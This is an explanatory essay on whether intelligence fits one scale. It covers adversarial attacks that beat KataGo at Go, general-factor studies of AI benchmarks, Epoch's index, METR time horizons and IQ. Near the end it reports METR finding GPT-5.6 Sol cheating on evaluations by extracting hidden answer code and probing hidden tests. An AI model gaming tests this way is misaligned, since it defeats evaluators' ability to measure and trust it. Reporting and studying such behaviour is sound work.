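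A human can win with the adversary's method, even though no human can consult a copy of the opponent's network as the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a program based on KataGo that had no connection to the team and was the strongest then playing on KGS. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues say that a professional who received nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. Handicap stones are the usual measure of a gap in Go, and by that measure Pelrine would be at least nine stones stronger than a program that normally beats everyone.

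At least two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it had 100,000 visits per move. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those scores are low, but an ordinary 17 kyu player should never beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Elo predicts a score of 3.5% for a player 576 points behind.

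### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions with a ring of this kind. This soon worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently.

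Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, whose developer had kept adding new positions to its training. They also tried two repairs. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they trained a new Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

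For each repaired program, they trained new adversaries:

| Program | New adversary's method | Program's search (visits per move) | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
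| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But each repair worked much better against attacks KataGo had already faced than against new ones. During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its training adversary, but the next adversary could usually beat it by changing the size or position of the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to defend against.

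The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training only against itself may never lead a program to explore such positions, but they didn't test this directly.

The most recent official version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether the versions used in 2025 and 2026 still had the weakness. Beating the known adversaries wouldn't show that the weakness was gone, because the May 2023 version also beat the original adversary easily until that adversary had more training.

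### Ordinary opponents and prepared ones

A defender of ratings can reply that such opponents are very rare. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Simple tricks, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, failed once KataGo used even four visits. Finding the ring strategy took the equivalent of more than six years of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

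In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues argue more generally that games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the room for loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The shape is wide in the middle, where many styles of play form such loops, and narrows towards the tip, where the best players mostly line up in order. Wang and colleagues point out that this would make comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo mostly transitive, and they present their adversary as a significant exception.

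Both can be right, because "mostly" allows exceptions and rare exceptions barely change a rating. Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 games, wins all 990 against ordinary opponents and loses nine of the other ten to someone who knows about the ring. It has still scored 99.1%, so its rating stays very high. That rating is a good guide to its next game against an ordinary opponent, but it predicts the wrong winner for a game against the person who knows about the ring.

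Greater strength doesn't reliably remove such exceptions either. As its training progressed, the adversary did worse against an early, weaker version of KataGo than against the latest one. The team's Go expert thought this was because the early version, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones.

A large rating gap is good evidence about who will win a game between two players who prepared in the usual way, even if they have never met. It is much weaker evidence if the lower-rated player has studied this particular opponent for weaknesses, especially if he can practise against an exact copy. It is also weaker if the higher-rated player can't learn from a defeat. A professional who lost a ring of stones to Pelrine would presumably watch for the trick in the next game, but JBXKata005 kept losing to it.

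## Whether intelligence forms a single scale

A single rating sometimes predicts the wrong winner even in Go, which is one game with one aim. Intelligence covers a far wider range of tasks. Putting it on one scale makes most sense if minds that do well at one kind of task also do well at the others, as tends to be true of people.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Someone who scores above average on vocabulary will probably score above average on arithmetic too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that later researchers found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

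A general factor condenses these correlations into one score per person. One common way to calculate it is principal component analysis. The analyst rescales the tests so that they all have the same spread, then finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. This total is the first principal component. The more strongly the tests correlate, the more of the variation in the scores it accounts for. If ten tests all correlate with each other at *r*, and *r* isn't negative, its share is:

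share of variation = (1 + 9*r*) / 10

If ten tests are unrelated, one number can capture 10% of the variation in their scores, which is one test's worth. The share rises to 46% if the tests have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and to 100% if they are perfectly correlated. Krakauer puts the typical share for people at 40 to 60%, so one number misses about half of the variation in their scores.

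That number is still useful. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, so the choice of set made little difference. The factor also predicts education, job performance and health.

Psychologists disagree about what produces the general factor. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but a general factor can appear without any general ability behind it, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Two tests then share 25 abilities on average, so their correlation is about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would account for about 55% of the variation, well within the range found in human test scores, even though none of the 100 abilities is general.

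Whatever its cause, the factor describes how people differ from one another, and other minds may differ from people in other ways. Adults with long arms usually have long legs, so a single "size" factor summarises human limbs fairly well. The same factor would be little help in comparing a gibbon, which has very long arms and short legs, with a kangaroo, which has short arms and long legs.

The general factor also leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost any sighted adult can find a cup on a cluttered table, so scores on a test of that would barely vary and would contribute almost nothing to the factor. A machine might still be unable to do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that seeing the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, and they see no clear reason to treat it as the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Language models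 can already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such a score is evidence about other abilities because the abilities correlate, but nobody can assume that they correlate in the same way in a machine.

### General factors among AI models

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors among 29 language models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The three weren't independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

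Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), had many more models to study. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks.

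| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but all of them are higher than the usual human figure.

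Part of the reason is that AI models keep improving. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, early AI models do badly on nearly every benchmark and recent ones do well, so the benchmarks correlate even if they test unrelated skills. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It gives the same warning about these figures.

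Krakauer also subtracted the main factor, after which the average correlation between the five benchmarks was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation, but the arithmetic alone would produce a similar figure. When five tests have almost equal weights in the main factor, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. A surplus on one test then means a deficit on others, so the average correlation is near −0.25 whether or not the models specialise. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, though 19 models are too few for firm conclusions.

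He also suggests that the general factor has been weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, though the second group had just four models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) later found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in a set of the most advanced models, so the general factor has not disappeared.

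The largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 4,000 models. It concluded that the usual ways of reporting scores understate how strongly benchmarks are related. It also found that some test items were related in ways the abilities under test didn't explain, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes a smaller share of the variation, about half, to the main factor. It also describes a weaker second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on this component are good at working through computer tasks on their own but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on such computer tasks.

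Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities, all of which developers work on because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts the second component as slight evidence for many separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

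According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac found that the benchmarks mostly measure acquired knowledge and skill, with little evidence of an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. They therefore preferred the term "artificial achievement" to "artificial intelligence".

The number of factors also depends on which models and tests the researcher includes. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to models that keep changing and benchmark sets that are too narrow to represent every kind of mental task. Krakauer adds that today's language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could give them similar strengths and weaknesses.

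*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) provides some direct evidence of that similarity. It estimated the levels of eight abilities in each of several AI systems. The resulting profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. One number works fairly well for comparing systems whose profiles have the same shape, but much less well for comparing them with people or with a program that only plays Go.

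### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the correlations into a score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method because benchmarks stop distinguishing models as the models improve. An easy benchmark can't separate two strong models that both score nearly 100%, and a hard one can't separate two weak models that both score zero. But if enough models in between have been tested on both, their results place the two benchmarks on a common scale, much as shared opponents allow chess players who never meet to be rated on one scale.

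The index uses three kinds of number: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Elo curve with a benchmark in the opponent's place. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate this:

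| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A statistical program estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit the whole table of scores. It produces a range of plausible values for each, and Epoch AI publishes a model's average capability value as its index, with a range around it. The zero point is arbitrary, as in chess ratings, and so is the unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

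Since every slope is positive, the formula predicts that the model with the higher index will score at least as well on every benchmark. If two models each win on some benchmarks, the formula has to treat one model's wins as noise. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't fully describe a model's capabilities. They tried the formula on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

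The prediction errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI says highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general index of 160. KataGo, which can only play Go, couldn't get an index because a model needs results on at least four benchmarks.

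A model's ranking can also depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible for comparing commercial AI models, but someone who cared mainly about vision or physical dexterity would choose other tests and could get a different ranking.

### The case against one scale

Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in the *WIRED* article *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions and doesn't form a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He sees no scientific evidence that anyone could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Similarly, a calculator already outdoes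 people at arithmetic.

Some of Kelly's supporting arguments are weaker. He notes that every living species has been evolving for equally long, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. That is a good objection to ranking species by how evolved they are, but it is irrelevant to whether bacteria can do as much as people. He also predicts that no single AI will do everything better than humans, arguing that a general tool can't beat specialised ones. Language models are at least a partial counterexample. Epoch AI notes that models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

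Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it works for a wider range of goals and environments. To measure it with one number, they argue, someone would have to divide all mental work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, test a system on all of them and combine the results. If one way of doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable way will give it a very different figure, and nothing in the system shows which is right.

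They call it anthropocentric to take human abilities as the standard, though this is the obvious solution. People can't detect electric fields in water, and they would achieve very few of their goals in the deep sea. A dolphin that judged people by their performance there would make the same mistake as a person who judges a chess program by its conversation.

They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different mental skills correlate poorly even in humans. That view is hard to reconcile with the consistent positive correlations that Krakauer describes. But their argument about machines doesn't depend on Gardner's view, because a strong general factor in people would still describe only people.

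Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI has superhuman abilities but also fails in ways few humans would. They don't think such a failure proves a system unintelligent. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an example of an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did very well on tests of reasoning and coding but solved only 3 of 85 visual problems involving things like counting shapes and tangled loops. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 9. The three people who took the test averaged 96.1%. No model solved any of the five tangled-loop problems, all of which the three people solved.

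Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the top models do badly get more attention, so the published examples probably exaggerate how uneven AI is. Such weaknesses can also disappear quickly. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. A commenter replied that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, had produced the right number of words.

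Some users still find newer models uneven. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he also says that most of the feedback on the model had been negative.

Even two leading models in the same field can have different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 percentage points, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Each model had only five attempts at a task, so luck probably explains some of these differences.

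### One number for every possible agent

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't use human abilities as its standard. They called it universal intelligence, and it applies to any agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment might be a maze, a card game or anything else that a computer program could simulate. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the total, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate this weighted total exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, but it defines what a single scale would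 measure.

This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because the weights follow from a rule instead of somebody's opinion about which tasks matter. However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose we count only two environments, which take 10 and 12 bits in one programming language, and these lengths are reversed in another. Agent P earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second, while agent Q does the opposite. P then scores four times as high as Q with the first language but only a quarter as high with the second.

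These lengths can differ only by a limited amount between any two general-purpose languages, because a program can include a translator from one language to the other. But the limit can be very large, since a designer could create a language in which one short command produces an environment that would take thousands of bits to describe in another. Legg and Hutter's defenders could require a simple, natural language, but they would then have to decide what counts as natural, and that decision sets the weights.

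### Better at everything

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But they argue that humans far outdo chimpanzees even though intelligence isn't a single quantity in animals either, and that a machine could similarly outdo humans, even if it has limitations of its own.

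Whether this works depends on how the abilities line up. Suppose three agents have these scores out of 100 on four abilities:

| Ability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Planning | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Vision | 100 | 90 | 20 |

A is better than B at everything, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with chimpanzees. C is more like a current language model, excellent at language and mathematics but poor at vision. The next table gives overall scores for A, B and C under three sets of weights.

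| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equal | 85 | 60 | 70 |
| Language 40%, mathematics 40%, planning 10%, vision 10% | 85 | 51 | 88 |
| Vision 70%, the others 10% each | 94 | 78 | 40 |

A beats B whatever the weights, because its overall lead is a weighted average of its leads on the four abilities, which are all positive. The same is true of any formula that gives a higher total whenever every ability rises, even if each ability has only an ordinal scale. For example, relabelling the vision scores so that B gets 30 instead of 90 would still leave A ahead, provided the new labels keep everyone in order. "A is more intelligent than B" therefore has a clear meaning without a single scale, and Kelly is wrong to call all such comparisons meaningless.

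A and C each score higher than the other on some abilities, so their order depends on the weights. C ranks above A if language and mathematics count for most, but below A if all four abilities count equally. If vision dominates the weighting, C ranks below even B. Saying that C is more intelligent than A is therefore partly a claim about which abilities matter.

The size of the gap depends on the weights in both comparisons. A leads B by 25 points with equal weights, 34 with the second set and 16 with the third. Other weights could produce any lead from 10 to 40 points, and rescaling the individual abilities could change it further. A system that is better at every ability therefore ranks higher, but the size of its lead depends on how the scale is built.

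Real animals rarely fit the comparison between A and B perfectly. A commenter on the forum post about intelligence graphs suggests that a chimpanzee would beat even an athletic human at choosing a safe path through the treetops. Yudkowsky and Soares give no test results showing that humans are ahead on every ability, and a single exception makes the profiles cross.

A few exceptions don't matter much if the leads elsewhere are large. Suppose humans lead chimpanzees by 60 points on every ability except finding a way through trees, where they trail by 20. The chimpanzee comes out ahead only if that skill gets more than three-quarters of the total weight. Few people would weight it that heavily, so the ranking holds for most practical purposes.

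The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such exceptions, because it requires the machine to be far ahead only in "virtually all domains of interest". Under this definition, people don't have to weigh language against vision, but they still have to decide which domains are of interest.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that is better than people at some things and worse at others is much more likely than one that is better at virtually everything. One forum commenter expects this mixed phase to be short. He thinks AI will go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so a single scale will describe the overall change reasonably well. If the phase lasts much longer, any date for AI "passing human level" will depend on which abilities people count.

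## Whether one gap can be called larger than another

People can disagree about the size of a gap even when they agree on which abilities to measure. Chess has just one skill to measure, but two people who accept the same rating for every player can still disagree about how one gap compares with another.

### Three answers from one set of chess ratings

A long argument on an internet forum concerned three chess ratings, all rough guesses: 0 for a very weak player, 1000 for the median among people who play chess, and 3000 for the best. The table shows how much larger the upper gap is than the lower one.

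| Way of measuring a gap | From 0 to 1000 | From 1000 to 3000 | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Odds of winning | 316 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 316 |
| Difference in 10^(rating/400) | 315 | 31.6 million | 100,000 |

The last row uses another form of the Elo formula, in which each player has a strength of 10^(rating/400) and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. The three players have strengths of 1, 316 and about 31.6 million, and the last row shows the difference between each strength and the next.

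The person who began the argument claimed that the gap between the median chess player and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between a weak player and the median. They reasoned that Elo ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. Equal steps in rating would then correspond to larger and larger steps in chess ability, and finding the true size of a gap would require undoing the logarithm.

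A critic replied that odds are a poor way to compare gaps. Odds multiply when gaps are added, so two 1,000-point gaps, each with odds of 316 to 1, make up the upper gap, with odds of about 100,000 to 1. Comparing the odds makes the upper gap 316 times as large as a 1,000-point gap, which is strange when it is only twice as long. A diagram that places people along a line has the same problem, because readers judge a long gap by how many short ones would fit inside it.

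The critic also gave the example of a player who gains 50 rating points by solving puzzles, then another 50 by studying openings. Each gain multiplies the player's odds against a given opponent by 1.33, so it seems natural to say that the puzzles and the openings helped equally, as the ratings imply. On the strength scale, a player who began at 1 would rise to 1.33 and then to 1.78, so the openings would seem to have helped a third more than the puzzles. If the player had studied openings first, the puzzles would have seemed more useful.

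A fourth answer is that the two gaps are almost the same size when measured by expected score. The median player should score 0.997 points per game against the very weak one, and the best player should score 0.99999 against the median. At one point in the discussion, odds were treated as expected scores, which cannot exceed one point per game.

### What would justify a unit

The point about fitting copies is a good objection to comparing odds, but it doesn't rule out the strength scale, because differences in strength add up too, as differences between any numbers do. Rating points have the advantage that the same gap predicts the same result anywhere on the scale. On the strength scale, a difference of 99 gives odds of 100 to 1 between players with strengths of 1 and 100, but an almost even game between players with strengths of 1,000,000 and 1,000,099.

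Strength would be the better unit in contests where people's contributions add up. In a raffle, each person's chance of winning depends on how many tickets they hold, so 316 people with one ticket each could together match someone with 316. Similarly, 316 slow people searching a field for a lost ring can cover as much ground as one person who is 316 times as fast. But nobody would expect 316 chess beginners to play as well as a median player just because they discussed each move.

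In the forum argument, the person who preferred odds asked the critic for the best linear measure of chess ability. That question has no answer until somebody says what makes two steps in ability equal. Equal steps could be ones that predict the same odds, as in Elo ratings, or ones that take the same number of handicap stones to offset, as in Go. They could also be ones that require the same amount of training or bring in the same amount of prize money. Each definition gives a legitimate unit for some purpose, but the units need not agree.

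Someone can also make the gap between the best players and everybody else look very wide by choosing a task that only the best can do. The critic suggested measuring how long a player needs to find a good new move in a well-known opening, and guessed that Carlsen would be at least 100 times as good as the median player.

### Two scales for the same AI models

AI models can be compared in the same way, because two organisations have measured some of the same models on different scales. Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to models' scores on many benchmarks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses the time horizon.

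Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed professionals on most of them. The tasks include choosing the right file from four names, which takes a person three seconds; fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes; and making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, which takes eight hours.

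They then gave each model about eight attempts at every task and fitted this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time people took, averaged over their successful attempts, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo curve, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of *t* as its rating. Epoch AI's formula has the same shape, but Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people took.

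The curve matters because a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds on only half of two-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, this model succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, just over a third of four-hour tasks and just under a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

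The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, because AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

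In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 have figures on both task sets and on Epoch AI's index, so we can compare the step from GPT-4 to o3 with the step from o3 to GPT-5.

| Measure | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 | First step divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 147.1 | 150.0 | 7.3 |
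| Time horizon, minutes | 3.5 | 121 | 214 | 1.3 |
| Time horizon, doublings since GPT-4 | 0 | 5.11 | 5.93 | 6.2 |
| Time horizon on the older tasks, minutes | 5.4 | 94 | 138 | 2.0 |
| Time horizon on the older tasks, doublings since GPT-4 | 0 | 4.12 | 4.68 | 7.4 |

The step from GPT-4 to o3 is about seven times as large as the next step in index points, but only 1.3 times as large in minutes of time horizon. If the time horizon is measured in doublings instead, the ratio is nearly the same as in index points.

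There is a good case for counting doublings. Going from 3.5-minute tasks to 33.5-minute tasks lets a model do very different work, while going from 121 to 151 minutes changes little, though both are gains of 30 minutes. The fitted curve makes the same assumption, because it treats difficulty as depending on the logarithm of a task's length. Partly for this reason, the agreement between doublings and index points doesn't independently confirm either unit. Both methods also use a curve that turns equal steps into equal changes in log odds, and both include many software tasks.

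Minutes could still be the right unit for a practical question, such as how much working time a single successful attempt would save. Although minutes are a ratio scale for task length, they aren't necessarily one for ability, so a model with a 200-minute horizon may not be twice as capable as one with a 100-minute horizon.

The choice of unit also affects how the trend looks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth when measured in minutes but a steady rise when measured in doublings. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't tell from either whether AI progress is "really" accelerating.

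The ratios in the table are imprecise. METR gives 95% intervals of 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. If GPT-5's true figure were 480 and the other two figures were right, the second step would be about three times as large as the first in minutes, instead of slightly smaller. Errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, which makes such a large change less likely. In March 2026, after publishing these figures, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

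The times also depend on which people METR measures. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If contractors always took ten times as long, every horizon would be ten times as long and the ratios in the table would stay the same. But the factor varied, so measuring a different group of people could change the ratios as well as the horizons.

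### One model with three time horizons

Scoring rules can change a gap even more than the unit does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used code hidden in its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

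METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.7 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 4.3 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 6.2 |

GPT-5 is 5.9 doublings above GPT-4. Depending on the treatment of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5 is therefore either less than a third of that gap or slightly larger than it. (The comparison uses METR's January figures for the older models.)

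METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring whether a model can do the work. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, in which case the lowest figure is too low. Leaving out these attempts isn't much better, because it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

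METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Even the enlarged task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

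Time horizon may also fail to measure gaps between the most capable AI systems. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, assumes that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, as would any better system built after it, even if the gap between the two mattered a great deal.

### Why "IQ 1000" has no defined meaning

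An IQ is a rank converted into a number, although it looks like a familiar unit. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people and rank the results. They then assign IQs that follow a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15.

| IQ | How many people score higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 |
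| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion |

The steps from IQ 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because IQ scores are assigned by fitting people's ranks to a normal curve, not because anyone has found equal differences in ability. Suppose the people at these three ranks answered 40, 45 and 60 questions correctly. If they had answered 40, 55 and 60 instead, their ranks would be the same and so would their IQs.

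IQ also has no true zero, so somebody with an IQ of 160 isn't 1.6 times as intelligent as average.

An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average. On the normal curve, about one person in 10^784 would score that high. There are only about eight billion people, so the highest possible rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A machine that scored higher than every human would rank first, but so would a much better machine, so their ranks among humans couldn't show how far apart they were.

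Chess ratings have gone far beyond the human range, and the results of games between programs determine how far apart those ratings should be. Nothing similar determines the difference between an IQ of 500 and one of 1000. Anyone who uses these numbers, even by analogy with chess, has to supply a new rule for extending the IQ scale.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of computing power

A 2026 online essay proposes one such rule, which measures intelligence by the logarithm of effective compute (the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The author's rough estimate is that each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

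The argument starts from AI benchmarks, where a model's success rate usually follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, most of these curves have similar widths. The author estimates that going from 10% to 90% takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute on average, for easy and hard benchmarks alike. On an ordinary scale, the curves would be lopsided, and those for harder benchmarks would be far wider.

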